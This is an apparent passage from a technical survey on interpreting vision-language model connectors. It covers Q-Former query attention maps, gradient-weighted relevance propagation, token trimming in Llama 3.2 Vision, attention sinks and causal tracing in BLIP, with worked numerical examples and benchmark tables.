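The maximum in $c_o$ doesn't show what any single visual token contains. Jiang and colleagues mapped objects onto the image only for LLaVA, and Krojer and colleagues list Q-Formers among the connectors they have not tested. Even if a lens finds the word "dog" in one of the 32 tokens, the analyst can't place the word in the picture without knowing which patches the corresponding learned query attended to. That can be hard to establish, since attention maps in *Slot-VLM* (2024) show the same BLIP-2 query focusing on different regions in different heads.

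## Reading a Q-Former query by query

Unlike a projector's visual tokens, a Q-Former's have no known place in the image. To trace where a token's content came from, an analyst has to work out which patch vectors the corresponding learned query took information from. The analyst can start with the cross-attention weights. Let $A_{h,q,i}$ be the weight that learned query $q$ gives patch $i$ in head $h$ of one cross-attention layer. For BLIP-2 with a 224-pixel image, the analyst drops the weight on the summary vector, arranges the other 256 weights in a 16 × 16 grid and lays the grid over the image. With 32 queries, 12 heads and six cross-attention layers, a single image gives 2,304 such maps.

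### Raw attention maps

The appendix of *Slot-VLM* shows 384 BLIP-2 maps for each of two images, one for every combination of head and query. Within a head, a few queries usually seemed to capture most of the information. The queries showed no clear division of labour, such as one for people and another for the background. Two images are too few to rule out specialisation that appears only across many, but they are a good reason not to assign a query a role based on one striking map.

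Some overlap between queries follows from the design. In a Q-Former, the softmax runs over patches, so any number of queries can give the same patch a high weight. Slot attention, which Slot-VLM uses instead, runs the softmax over the queries, or "slots":

$$\text{Q-Former: }\ \sum_i A_{h,q,i}=1 \qquad\qquad \text{slot attention: }\ \sum_q A_{q,i}=1 .$$

If one slot has 0.9 of the attention weight on a patch, the others share the remaining 0.1, which pushes the slots towards different parts of the picture. In BLIP-2's Q-Former, each query's weights on the patches and the summary vector sum to one. A query with a faint map has therefore either spread its attention thinly over many patches or put most of it on the summary vector, which the map leaves out.

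Video Q-Formers show similar overlap. *Slot-VLM* includes a comparison model in which eight queries attend to each of eight frames. Most positions in a frame contributed to a couple of queries, and each query mixed several parts of the scene. In another model, which applied a Q-Former to one location over time, a single query often covered different events, or all the queries shared them evenly.

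Queries can specialise when training requires it. *Temporal Perceiver* (2022) describes a model that finds boundaries between events in a video. An extra loss tied some of its queries to boundary features, and in the last of six layers most of these queries attended to the matching boundaries. In the first two layers, the queries drew on the whole video, so an attention map from one layer can misrepresent what a query ends up with.

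Queries also exchange information between cross-attention layers, so query 7 may hold something that only query 12 took from the image. In BLIP-2, the first cross-attention layer doesn't have this problem. *Aligning Pre-trained Models for Spoken Language Translation* (2024) points out that a Q-Former's first self-attention layer receives only the learned queries. Its output is the same for every input, so differences between first-layer maps come entirely from the patches. In InstructBLIP, that self-attention layer also receives the instruction, so the maps can differ for that reason too.

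### Testing whether a query has a fixed role

With thousands of maps per image, the analyst needs a number instead of an impression. One option is to average a query's maps over heads, giving $\bar A_{q,i}(x)$ for image $x$, and compute how much each weight varies across images:

$$V_q=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathrm{Var}_x\big(\bar A_{q,i}(x)\big).$$

The value is low if the query attends to the same places, or spreads its attention in the same way, whatever the picture shows, and high if its attention depends on the picture's content.

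*MoETok* (2026) uses a measure of this kind on an image tokenizer, a network that compresses a picture into a short sequence of tokens and rebuilds the picture from them. Each query's values were very similar on 50,000 ImageNet images and 30,000 COCO images, so they seem to describe the query rather than the dataset. The researchers then set one query's token to zero at a time and recorded which pixels changed. When they removed one of what they call Detail queries, the pixels changed where that query had attended. Another group, Content queries, attended to different places in different images, and removing one changed almost nothing in the rebuilt picture.

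The same test works on a VLM. The analyst replaces one visual token with its average over many other images and measures the change in the probability of the correct answer. If the probability doesn't change, the token may be useless, or another token may hold the same information, so it is worth also removing groups of queries with similar maps.

Without such a test, an attention map is easy to overinterpret. *Perceive, Query & Reason* (2024) plots the attention of question-guided queries over a video's frames and finds the highest weights spread across the whole video. It concludes that the module can identify the most important frames. A module that ignored the question could produce the same spread, and only removing the highlighted frames would show whether the module had found the important ones.

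Speech models often avoid the problem by restricting what a query can read. *Adaptive Inner Speech-Text Alignment for LLM-based Speech Translation* (2025) uses one learned query for each window of 17 frames, about a third of a second. Each output therefore has a known place in time, and no other query shares its window. The earlier *Connecting Speech Encoder and Large Language Model for ASR* (2023) applied a two-block Q-Former with several queries to the encoder's output, which leaves open how the queries divide the work, as in BLIP-2.

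### Relevance propagation

An attention map shows what a query read in one layer. It doesn't show whether the language model used any of it for a particular word. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, developed a method that makes this connection, usually called GAE. It first weights each attention map by its gradient. If $y$ is the model's score for the chosen word and $A_h$ the attention map of head $h$, then

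$$\bar A=\frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\left(\frac{\partial y}{\partial A_h}\odot A_h\right)^{\!+},$$

where $\odot$ multiplies matching entries and the plus sign sets negative results to zero.

The gradient adds something that raw attention lacks. A head's output for query $q$ is $o_q=\sum_i A_{q,i}v_i$, with $v_i$ the value vector of patch $i$, so

$$\frac{\partial y}{\partial A_{q,i}}=\frac{\partial y}{\partial o_q}\cdot v_i .$$

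A patch scores highly only if its value vector points in a direction that raises the word's score. Multiplying by $A_{q,i}$ roughly estimates how far the word's score would fall if the analyst set that one weight to zero.

The method then carries these scores through the layers in two tables. $R^{qq}$ records how much each learned query depends on the others and starts as the identity matrix. $R^{qp}$ records how much each query depends on each patch and starts at zero. A self-attention layer updates both:

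$$R^{qq}\leftarrow R^{qq}+\bar A R^{qq},\qquad R^{qp}\leftarrow R^{qp}+\bar A R^{qp}.$$

A cross-attention layer adds new information from the patches:

$$R^{qp}\leftarrow R^{qp}+(\bar R^{qq})^{\top}\bar A\,\bar R^{pp}.$$

Here $\bar R$ is the identity plus the accumulated part of $R$, with each row of that part scaled to sum to one. $R^{pp}$ is the equivalent for patches of the query matrix $R^{qq}$, and it stays the identity if the analysis begins at the vision encoder's output.

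GAE was not built for a chain of separate models. Yao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *DeCo*, extended it to VLMs under the name R-GAE. They apply the self-attention rule through the language model to get one relevance score per visual token, which they call the text-to-query map. The Q-Former's own layers give the query-to-patch map. With $M$ queries and $N$ patches, the product

$$\underbrace{R_{\text{text}\to\text{patch}}}_{1\times N}=\underbrace{R_{\text{text}\to\text{query}}}_{1\times M}\;\underbrace{R_{\text{query}\to\text{patch}}}_{M\times N}$$

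assigns the word's dependence on the image to individual patches. For a sentence, Yao and colleagues average each map over the words. The multiplication has to come first, because multiplying two averaged maps gives a different result. Their description also starts every map as an identity matrix, which can't be right for a table of 64 queries by 576 patches. Zero, as in the original method, is the sensible starting value.

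### A worked example

Suppose a model uses the word "leash" to describe a picture. The picture has three patches, showing a dog, the leash and some grass. The Q-Former has two learned queries and two single-head layers, cross-attention followed by self-attention.

| | Dog | Leash | Grass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query 1, attention | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Query 1, gradient | 0.5 | 1.0 | −1.0 |
| Query 1, weighted | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0 |
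| Query 2, attention | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Query 2, gradient | 0.5 | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| Query 2, weighted | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.10 |

The weighted rows form the query-to-patch map after cross-attention. In the self-attention layer, suppose query 1 attends to query 2 with a weighted score of 0.5 and all other scores are zero. Query 1 then gains half of query 2's row, and its row becomes (0.40, 0.40, 0.05). Query 2 contributed 0.30 of the 0.40 score for the leash, so most of query 1's information about the leash came through query 2 rather than directly from the image.

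If the text-to-query map is (0.2, 0.6), the product is

$$\begin{pmatrix}0.2&0.6\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0.40&0.40&0.05\\0.10&0.60&0.10\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0.14&0.44&0.07\end{pmatrix},$$

and the leash comes out clearly on top. Multiplying the same text-to-query map by the raw attention weights would give 0.26, 0.20 and 0.34, which puts the grass first.

### Checking a relevance map

Chefer and colleagues checked their maps by removing tokens and measuring accuracy on 10,000 questions about photographs. If a map is right, accuracy should drop quickly when the most relevant image tokens are removed first and hold up when the least relevant are removed first. In LXMERT, a 2019 model that joins image and text by cross-attention, accuracy held up well after they had removed more than 80 percent of the image tokens, starting with the least relevant.

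They also tested DETR, an object detector in which each decoder query stands for one possible object, so its row of the map should outline that object. The outlines reached an average precision of 13.1, compared with 5.6 for the last layer's raw attention. Both figures are low, even though the researchers counted an overlap of 0.2 with the true outline as a match. DETR's queries are easier to interpret than BLIP-2's because training assigns each one an object to detect.

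Several features of the method can distort a map. Setting negative scores to zero hides patches that count against a word. In DeCo's version, a patch is a position in the encoder's output whose vector may include information from neighbouring parts of the picture. *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026) also notes that gradient-based scores can shrink or explode as they pass through many layers. It instead uses layer-wise relevance propagation, which keeps the total relevance constant from layer to layer but needs special rules for each type of operation.

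*GLIMPSE* (2025) keeps gradient-weighted attention and weights each layer by combining the size of its gradients with a factor proportional to $\exp(\lambda_d\,\ell)$, so deeper layers count for more. With $\lambda_d=0.1$, the last of 32 layers would count 22 times as much as the first, before accounting for gradient size. This could hide image information that the language model reads in its early layers, so an analyst who wants to know which layers read that information should set $\lambda_d$ to zero.

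### DeCo's maps: zebras and remote controls

Yao and colleagues used R-GAE to compare connectors in models that were otherwise the same, each with LLaVA-1.5's vision encoder and language model. For the maps, a Q-Former reduced the 576 patch vectors to 64 visual tokens. The researchers traced the words of a correct description supplied with the image, so that all the models had the same target.

In a photograph of zebras, different queries picked out the animals, parts of their bodies, their striped texture and the grassland behind them. But many maps were nearly identical, and similar patterns appeared in other images. More queries don't necessarily add information. *SLQ* (2026), which attaches learned queries to a frozen multimodal model for search, tested between 1 and 32 queries and found that performance fell at 32. The paper attributes this to redundancy and overfitting.

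The best-known example in DeCo shows several remote controls, one of which has purple and red buttons. With an MLP connector, the text-to-patch map highlighted the correct remote. With the Q-Former, two queries had nearly identical maps of the same panel on one of the remotes, no query clearly picked out the coloured buttons, and the description's words depended on the wrong patches. The results were similar in a second example, which involved a boy's red and white tennis shoes. In a third, one query captured a small orange pickup truck in traffic, and the Q-Former's text-to-patch map was correct.

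Yao and colleagues derive what they call "double abstraction" from these cases. The Q-Former first reduces the patches to a limited set of concepts, and the language model then has to extract what it needs from those concepts. Anything lost in the first step is unavailable to the language model. They propose to leave the selection to the language model and shorten the sequence by averaging neighbouring patch vectors.

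The maps support only part of this. They cover a few selected images, and a relevance map can't distinguish a colour that is missing from one that is present but unused. Audio language models can fail to use information they contain. *Where Does the Sound Go?* (2026) found that a linear probe at the last layer recovered emotion and other acoustic cues much more accurately than the models' answers did. A colour probe on the 64 visual tokens would directly test whether the remotes' colour is present.

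The comparison with average pooling is also weak because the two query-to-patch maps are made differently. Yao and colleagues derive the Q-Former's map from measured attention and gradients, but they fill in the pooling map by rule, dividing each token's relevance equally among the patches in its window. A visual token whose window covers the buttons is therefore always mapped to them, even if their colour can no longer be recovered after averaging nine patch vectors.

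Yao and colleagues also compared R-GAE with raw attention on one image. Raw attention highlighted an irrelevant patch of sky, and most of the error came from the language model's last layer. The two methods' query-to-patch maps looked alike, which they attribute to their Q-Former having only one cross-attention layer. The two methods could disagree much more in BLIP-2, whose Q-Former has six.

### DeCo's training results

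The training comparison is stronger evidence because it measures the models' answers. Yao and colleagues trained each connector on LLaVA-1.5's data, which has 558,000 image-text pairs followed by 665,000 instruction examples. In the second stage, they also adjusted the language model with low-rank updates. The compressed models had 144 visual tokens here, compared with 64 in the maps, so pooling averaged four patches at a time. RefCOCO tests whether a model can draw a box around a described object, and TextVQA tests whether it can answer questions about writing in photographs.

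| Connector | Visual tokens | RefCOCO | POPE | GQA | TextVQA | VizWiz |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | 576 | 46.9 | 86.8 | 56.5 | 58.4 | 50.2 |
| Q-Former | 144 | 15.1 | 79.0 | 48.6 | 50.7 | 51.2 |
| C-Abstractor | 144 | 40.6 | 84.5 | 52.6 | 55.9 | 47.8 |
| Average pooling | 144 | 43.4 | 85.9 | 54.1 | 56.2 | 49.7 |

DeCo's abstract reports gains of 0.9 percent on general benchmarks, 7.1 percent on locating objects and 2.9 percent on open questions. These figures match the average relative improvement over C-Abstractor, the strongest compressing alternative, not over the Q-Former. Pooling beat the Q-Former by far more in most tests, scoring almost three times as high on RefCOCO and averaging 56.0 against 40.9 on six tests of spatial understanding. The exception is VizWiz, where the Q-Former scored higher than even the uncompressed MLP.

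C-Abstractor's results are evidence against double abstraction as the main reason for the Q-Former's lower scores. C-Abstractor has no learned queries. It applies convolutional layers, averages neighbouring vectors and then applies more convolutional layers. Despite all this processing before the language model, it scored close to plain pooling. Like pooling, it keeps each visual token tied to a region of the picture, so the loss of position seems a better explanation for the Q-Former's scores. This fits the probing results on frozen Q-Formers, where positions were also hard to read.

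The Q-Former in this experiment was also a weak version. It had two layers, and its weights came from BLIP-2, but BLIP-2 has only 32 learned queries, so most of the 144 used here must have been initialized another way. It was then trained on about 1.2 million examples, compared with 129 million images for BLIP-2. The pretraining loss fell faster with pooling, as expected for a connector with so little to learn.

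Yao and colleagues limit the advantage they claim for pooling to settings with little data and computing power, and accept that with ample training the choice of connector tends to matter little. They also acknowledge that pooling can erase fine detail at high compression. When they varied the number of tokens from 400 down to 64, they judged 144 the best balance. The results show that pooling is the better choice when data and computing power are limited, but not what a well-trained Q-Former with six cross-attention layers discards.

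### Which sublayers change during fine-tuning

In *Towards Efficient Visual-Language Alignment of the Q-Former for Visual Reasoning Tasks*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024) asked which parts of InstructBLIP's Q-Former matter for different tasks, rather than what each query reads. They used LoRA, a fine-tuning method that freezes a weight matrix $W$ and learns a small update $\Delta W=BA$, where the rank $r$ is the number of columns in $B$ and rows in $A$. For a 768 × 768 matrix, a rank of 8 means training 12,288 numbers instead of 589,824.

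AdaLoRA, a later version, distributes the rank during training. It writes the update as $\Delta W=BEA$, with $E$ a diagonal matrix of strengths $\lambda_i$, and scores each component by

$$S_i=s(\lambda_i)+\operatorname{mean}_j\, s(B_{ji})+\operatorname{mean}_j\, s(A_{ij}),$$

where $s$ measures how sensitive the training loss is to a number, and the two means run over column $i$ of $B$ and row $i$ of $A$. (The index order in the last term follows from the shape of $A$; the paper prints it the other way round.) The method gradually removes the components with the lowest scores. Kim and colleagues started every matrix at rank 12 and set a target of 8, so matrices that kept more than 8 did so at the expense of others.

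On IconQA, which has questions about abstract diagrams, the self-attention layers kept the most rank and cross-attention came second. On ScienceQA, where questions need more text and background knowledge, rank was spread more evenly and self-attention kept noticeably less. Feed-forward layers kept the least on average in both, but they kept more in the blocks that contain cross-attention, where they process information just read from the image. Captioning on Flickr30k resembled IconQA, and VizWiz was closer to ScienceQA. The IconQA and ScienceQA patterns held with two different language models.

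Kim and colleagues suggest that self-attention matters for perceptual tasks because it lets the learned queries use the instruction to pick out relevant image features. The Flickr30k result fits this explanation poorly. The instruction there is always to write a caption, so the queries have little to adapt to, yet self-attention still kept the most rank. The self-attention layers may have changed to coordinate the queries with one another.

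A parameter budget shows where changing the weights helped during fine-tuning, but not how much each layer contributes to the answer. A cross-attention layer that already attends to the right patches needs no update and will keep little rank, even if the model would fail without it. The comparison is also slightly uneven, because the researchers adapted two matrices in each self-attention layer and four in each cross-attention layer. They also ran their fine-tuning experiments only once. To measure contribution, an analyst would have to disable one sublayer at a time in the finished model. These limitations matter less for the practical result that updating less than 2 percent of the Q-Former's trainable parameters worked about as well as training all of them.

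### Training a Q-Former as a reading instrument

A Q-Former can also serve as a probe. The attention of its trained queries shows where the information was, whereas an ordinary probe gives only an accuracy. Baron, Dorfman and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis-by-Proxy*, used this to study a fault in Qwen-Image-Edit, an image editor that passes the image and the instruction through Qwen2.5-VL 7B once and gives the last layer's vectors to an image generator. They tested 200 scenes with several similar objects. When asked to draw a box around the intended object, Qwen2.5-VL did so correctly in 89.0 percent of the scenes, but the full system edited the right object in only 57.5 percent.

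To find out where in the VLM the object's position could be read, the researchers trained small six-layer Q-Formers to predict the object's bounding box from the frozen model's internal vectors.

1. They took 128,000 images with editing instructions and let the VLM itself write out the correct boxes, which became the training targets.
2. They trained one Q-Former on each layer of the VLM and compared how quickly the errors fell. Middle layers worked much better than the first or last ones.
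3. They trained another on layers 15 to 24 together, using only the vectors of the instruction's words. It learned fastest of all.
4. For each attention head $h$, query $q$ and layer $\ell$, they added up the attention over all tokens $i$, $A_{h,q}^{(\ell)}=\sum_i a_{h,q}^{(\ell,i)}$, and sorted the layers by this total.

Some heads put most of their attention on a single layer. On average, the layer with the most attention led the next by 0.6, so it received at least 60 percent of the total. That layer varied with the input, so Baron and colleagues took a vote among these "decisive" heads. If three heads attend most to layers 18, 18 and 21, the analyst looks at layer 18.

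Within the chosen layer, the same heads concentrated their attention on one token, usually an important noun or a position word. In an instruction to recolour the rightmost bird, one token received 65 percent of the attention. Within the VLM, such tokens attended to the part of the image showing the object to be edited, which independently supports this interpretation.

These queries are much tidier than BLIP-2's, probably because they were trained for a single, well-defined task. Their sparsity is also partly due to the method. Neighbouring layers of a VLM share most of their residual stream, so a head that finds the position in layer 18 doesn't need to read it again in layer 19. Attention to one layer therefore doesn't mean that the others lack the information. Similarly, a version that reads only instruction tokens can't show how much information the visual tokens hold. The comparison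 between layers is based on how quickly the errors fell, but learning may be slow just because the vectors are awkwardly scaled. Running the same training with shuffled boxes would show how much the small Q-Former can achieve by learning typical object positions.

Baron and colleagues also used the recovered positions to guide image edits. They drew the predicted box on the input picture and fine-tuned the image generator to follow it. An AI judge scored the edits from 0 to 4. The score for leaving the rest of the picture alone rose from 3.15 to 3.55, while the score for changing the target correctly rose from 3.23 to 3.33, which is within the margin of error. The improvement may also come partly from the fine-tuning, since the training and test pictures came from two halves of the same custom dataset.

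An analyst could use the same method to study a connector by training one small Q-Former on the patch vectors and an identical one on the visual tokens, both to predict the same labelled fact. The analyst would then compare their accuracy and which patches or tokens their heads select. If both succeed, but the second needs many visual tokens where the first needed one patch, the connector has preserved the fact but spread it across more tokens.

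## Tracing which visual tokens gated cross-attention layers read

In Flamingo and Llama 3.2 Vision, text tokens read the visual tokens only in the cross-attention layers added to the language model. In each of these layers, a text token receives a sum with one term per visual token, so an analyst can calculate exactly what each visual token contributes. The analyst still needs an intervention to show that the answer depends on that contribution.

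### What to record at each layer

Let $A_{h,t,i}$ be the weight that head $h$ gives visual token $i$ at text position $t$. Let $v_{h,i}$ be the token's value vector in that head, and $W_h$ the part of the layer's output matrix that belongs to the head. With gate $a$, the visual token adds

$$c_{t,i}=\tanh(a)\sum_h A_{h,t,i}\,W_h v_{h,i}$$

to the residual stream, and the total from the attention step is the sum of these vectors over all visual tokens. For each cross-attention layer, the analyst can proceed as follows.

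1. Note the value of $\tanh(a)$. It is the same for every input, so once is enough.
2. Run the model on an image and a question, and save the attention weights for every head and text position. Fast attention code usually discards the weights, so this may require a slower version.
3. Compute the length of $c_{t,i}$ for each visual token. In Llama 3.2 Vision, almost every visual token belongs to one patch, so the lengths form a map of the picture. In Flamingo, the analyst also has to trace each token back through the resampler.
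4. Divide the length of the layer's total addition by the length of the residual stream at that position.
5. Repeat with a second image and the same question. The difference between the two additions is the part that depends on the picture.

Keeping the text positions separate is useful because, as Vo points out, cross-attention allows a model to connect some words, such as nouns, to the image without connecting others.

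Step 3 matters because attention weights alone can mislead. Suppose a head gives one visual token a weight of 0.9 and another a weight of 0.1, and their value vectors have lengths of 0.2 and 4.0 after the output matrix. Their contributions are 0.18 and 0.40. An attention map would show the first token nine times as bright, but the second contributes more than twice as much. If $a=0.5$, the gate multiplies both contributions by $\tanh(0.5)\approx 0.46$, which leaves 0.08 and 0.18. The gate can't change how tokens rank within a layer, but it does affect comparisons between layers.

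Lengths can also mislead because contributions can reinforce or cancel each other. Before the gate, the sum of the two contributions in the example has length 0.58 if they point the same way and 0.22 if they point in opposite directions. A long contribution may also be irrelevant to the answer. The dot product of $c_{t,i}$ with the answer word's row in the language model's output matrix roughly estimates the token's direct effect on the answer, but it leaves out the contribution's effects through later layers.

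Each added block also has a feed-forward network, which runs at every text position whether or not the attention step has brought in anything useful. Its output therefore mixes image information with extra processing of the text, and only the comparison in step 5 can separate them. The *MOSS-VL Technical Report* (2026) describes a model with 12 gated cross-attention layers among 48, and with separate gates for attention and feed-forward.

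Once a text token has read the image, later tokens can get the information from it through self-attention, so the cross-attention weights at the last position may miss most of what the model uses. *Unveiling Effective In-Context Configurations for Image Captioning* (2025) deals with this problem in OpenFlamingo and IDEFICS, two open models based on Flamingo. To find out whether the models wrote captions from the image or copied from example captions in the prompt, the researchers compared the language model's attention with and without the image and treated the difference as the image's influence. This measure misses any change in the value vectors that leaves the attention weights the same.

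### Gate values in Flamingo

Alayrac and colleagues plotted the absolute value of $\tanh(a)$ during training for Flamingo-3B, the smallest version, which has a gated layer for each of the language model's 24 layers. The largest version has 12 gated layers for 80 language model layers. The absolute values grew quickly from zero in all layers and tended to be larger in deeper ones. They conclude that every layer seems to use visual information, but warn against drawing strong conclusions from the trend with depth, because the scale of the activations before the gate may also vary with depth.

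A layer with a smaller gate value can change the residual stream more than a layer with a larger one. Suppose an early layer has a gate of 0.2 and an attention output of length 50, and a late layer has a gate of 0.8 and an output of length 5. If the residual stream has length 100 at both, the early layer changes it by 10 percent and the late layer by 4 percent. In many transformers, the residual stream also tends to grow longer with depth, so a late layer needs a larger addition to have the same relative effect.

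The size of a gate means little by itself, because halving $\tanh(a)$ and doubling the output matrix leaves the layer's computation unchanged. A gate of zero shows that the attention step adds nothing, but a nonzero gate doesn't show that the text receives anything specific to the image. A layer that added the same vector for every image could still lower the training loss, for example by making caption-like text more likely.

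### Trimming visual tokens in Llama 3.2 Vision

Lee, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient LLaMA-3.2-Vision by Trimming Cross-attended Visual Features*, examined the attention weights of Llama 3.2 Vision 11B. This model has 1,601 visual tokens for a small image (1,600 patches and a summary vector) and up to 6,404 for a larger one. They summed the weights over all heads for an example image. Certain visual tokens received high attention from text tokens throughout the prompt, and these were mostly the same tokens in successive cross-attention layers.

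They used this pattern to make the model cheaper to run. In the first cross-attention layer, each head scores visual token $i$ by its total weight over the text tokens of the prompt:

$$p_{h,i}=\sum_{t}A_{h,t,i}.$$

Each head then selects a fixed fraction of the visual tokens, those with the highest scores. The model keeps every token that at least one head selected and drops the rest from all later cross-attention layers. This requires no retraining.

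The table gives the 11B model's scores and, in brackets, the percentage of visual tokens kept. SEED-Bench has multiple-choice questions, MMVP has questions about pairs of images that CLIP confuses, and LLaVA-Bench has open-ended questions.

| Selected by each head | SEED-Bench | MME | MMVP | LLaVA-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All tokens | 72.6 | 1,685.9 | 46.7 | 88.3 |
| 25% | 72.3 (61.5) | 1,687.3 (65.1) | 47.3 (61.9) | 88.1 (72.7) |
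| 20% | 72.1 (51.7) | 1,682.8 (53.7) | 47.3 (46.7) | 87.3 (61.6) |
| 15% | 71.4 (40.7) | 1,669.1 (41.6) | 45.3 (37.2) | 88.3 (49.1) |
| 10% | 69.8 (28.2) | 1,675.8 (28.9) | 39.3 (26.7) | 84.9 (35.3) |
| 5% | 62.3 (14.2) | 1,586.1 (15.5) | 33.0 (14.2) | 83.5 (20.5) |

Removing about half of the model's visual tokens after the first cross-attention layer has little effect on these scores. The 90B model behaved similarly, scoring 75.4 on SEED-Bench with 51 percent of the tokens and 76.3 with all of them. How many tokens can be removed depends on the questions. With a little over a quarter of the tokens, the 11B model's score on MME barely changed, but its score on MMVP dropped from 46.7 to 39.3.

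The percentages in brackets also show how much the heads agree. The model would keep 15 percent of the tokens if all heads selected the same 15 percent, and more than 99 percent if 32 heads each selected 15 percent independently. It kept around 40 percent, so the heads' selections overlap a lot but are not identical.

To test whether the model reads only the visual tokens with high attention weights, we can compare attention-based selection with selection that ignores attention. Lee and colleagues tried keeping every second visual token and keeping a random half. They compared these with attention-based settings that keep less than 50 percent of the tokens. The table below uses the attention-based settings closest to 50 percent, which makes the comparison fairer.

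| Tokens kept | SEED-Bench | MME | MMVP | LLaVA-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 72.6 | 1,685.9 | 46.7 | 88.3 |
| About half, by attention | 72.1 | 1,682.8 | 47.3 | 88.3 |
| Every second token | 71.8 | 1,627.7 | 46.0 | 85.9 |
| Random half | 67.0 | 1,537.1 | 44.7 | 83.2 |

On SEED-Bench, keeping every second token lowers the score by 0.8 points, and selecting tokens by attention lowers it by 0.5. The model therefore tolerates trimming on this test mainly because the tokens are redundant. Neighbouring patches look alike, and the encoder has already mixed information between them, so a kept token can substitute for a dropped neighbour. Selection by attention has a clearer advantage on MME and LLaVA-Bench. On MMVP the difference is only 1.3 points, or two of the 150 image pairs.

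The low scores for the random half are harder to explain. Gaps in the selection could contribute, but only about 3 percent of patches would be missing along with all four of their direct neighbours. The model may also need a few particular tokens, such as the summary vector, which a random selection drops half the time. Repeating the random selection with the most attended tokens always included would test this.

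The trimming also leaves the first cross-attention layer intact, so all the visual tokens can contribute to the text there, and the model could rely on that information later. The experiment therefore shows only that the later layers can do without half of the tokens, not that the whole model can.

### Attention sinks

Tokens that attract attention regardless of the text may be attention sinks. Softmax weights must sum to one, so a head has to assign weight even when no token is relevant. In language models, this weight often goes to the first token, whose value vectors are small and therefore add little to the head's output.

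Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *See What You Are Told*, found something similar among the visual tokens of LLaVA-1.5 7B, a token-insertion model. A few background tokens received high weights whether the text token was "knife" or "cup". Their residual stream vectors had extreme values in the same two of 4,096 dimensions as the language model's first token. To identify them, Kang and colleagues compared those dimensions with the vector's overall size:

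$$\phi(x)=\max_{d\in\{1415,\,2533\}}\frac{|x_d|}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{D}\sum_{k=1}^{D}x_k^2}} .$$

They counted a token as a sink if $\phi$ was at least 20, meaning that one entry makes up at least about a tenth of the vector's squared length. Blocking attention to these tokens did not significantly affect the model's performance. The tokens also added little to the residual stream, as in the example with weights of 0.9 and 0.1. *VisiPruner* (2025) likewise reports much smaller value vectors for visual sinks. In one of its examples, removing the sinks shifted about 95 percent of their attention weight to sinks in the text.

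*Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (Zhang, Martin and colleagues, 2026) tested ten newer models and found strong visual sinks in seven. In Qwen3-VL 8B, about four tokens per image received 66 percent of the attention from the question to the image. The language model seems to affect sinks more than the vision encoder does. InternVL3 8B and InternVL3.5 8B share an encoder but have different language models, and sinks received 2 percent of the image attention in the first and 24 percent in the second.

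The size-based measures of earlier work did not identify sinks reliably in every model family. A measure of direction did. Let $k_j$ be the key of visual token $j$, $\bar k$ the average key of the visual tokens, and $k_\star$ the key of the main sink in the text. Visual sinks have a high value of

$$\tilde c_j=\frac{(k_j-\bar k)\cdot(k_\star-\bar k)}{\lVert k_j-\bar k\rVert\,\lVert k_\star-\bar k\rVert}.$$

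Zhang and colleagues then edited the keys. When they gave eight random visual tokens the text sink's key, those tokens received 91 to 97 percent of the image attention. When they removed the shared direction from the real sinks, the attention returned to the text sink, and accuracy changed by at most three points in four models with strong sinks. This second edit greatly improved the attention maps. In InternVL3.5 8B, the most attended visual token was never on the object in question before the edit, but was on it in 72 percent of images afterwards.

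Gemma 4 was the exception. Most of its layers use a sliding window, so the question can attend only to recent tokens, which don't include the text sink. A few visual tokens act as sinks instead. When the researchers shrank the image so that the whole prompt fitted in the window, a third to a half of the question's attention in these layers moved back to the text. Unlike the sinks in the other models, Gemma's visual sinks have value vectors of ordinary size and dominate what the attention step adds.

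Gated cross-attention resembles the situation in Gemma 4, because the text sink is never available and all the weight has to go to visual tokens. The gate is a single number for the whole layer, so it can't close for one word and open for the next. A head with nothing to read for the current word therefore needs a visual token that adds little or always adds the same thing. This makes sinks a likely explanation for at least some of the pattern in Llama 3.2 Vision. But a stand-in sink can also contribute a lot, as in Gemma 4, so the analyst has to measure the contributions.

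Sinks can also originate in the vision encoder. *To Sink or Not to Sink* (2025) reports that visual tokens with long vectors in the encoder receive more attention from the language model. The effect was weakest in InternVL, which uses the encoder's final layer. The other models tested use the second-to-last layer. Llama 3.2 Vision takes features from several earlier encoder layers, so any long vectors there would reach its cross-attention layers.

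The key-direction measure does not apply directly to gated models, because the text sink has no key in a cross-attention layer. The analyst can instead look for visual tokens that get high attention weights at nearly all text positions, then replace their value vectors with averages over many other images while keeping their keys. This removes only the tokens' image-specific information and leaves the attention weights in that layer unchanged. If the answers don't change, the tokens were acting as sinks or held information that other tokens also supplied. Deleting the tokens is a less precise test, because the softmax then spreads their weight over the remaining tokens and changes their contributions too.

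### Causal tracing in BLIP

*Towards Vision-Language Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), the first causal tracing study of a VLM, examined BLIP, a small model with cross-attention but no gates. BLIP's question encoder reads the patch vectors by cross-attention, and its answer decoder then reads the question encoder's output. The study used questions about colour, which BLIP answered correctly 80 percent of the time.

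1. Run the model on the image and the question, and save the state of every text token at every layer.
2. Corrupt all 577 patch vectors with noise, which makes the answer wrong.
3. Run the model on the corrupted vectors, but restore one saved state, at layer $L$ and token $T$.
4. Measure how much of the correct answer's lost probability returns.

$$\Gamma_{L,T}=\frac{p_{\text{restored}}-p_{\text{corrupted}}}{p_{\text{clean}}-p_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

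If the correct answer has a probability of 0.8 with the clean image, 0.2 with the corrupted one and 0.5 after restoring one state, then $\Gamma=0.5$. The researchers averaged the results over 200 questions, with ten runs per question.

Of the question encoder's layers, numbered 0 to 11, only layer 11 had much effect, and it had this effect at every token. In the answer decoder, layers 9 to 11 had the most effect. The paper offers two explanations. The image may not matter until the last layers, with BLIP processing vision and language independently before then, or the last layers may override earlier ones that also matter.

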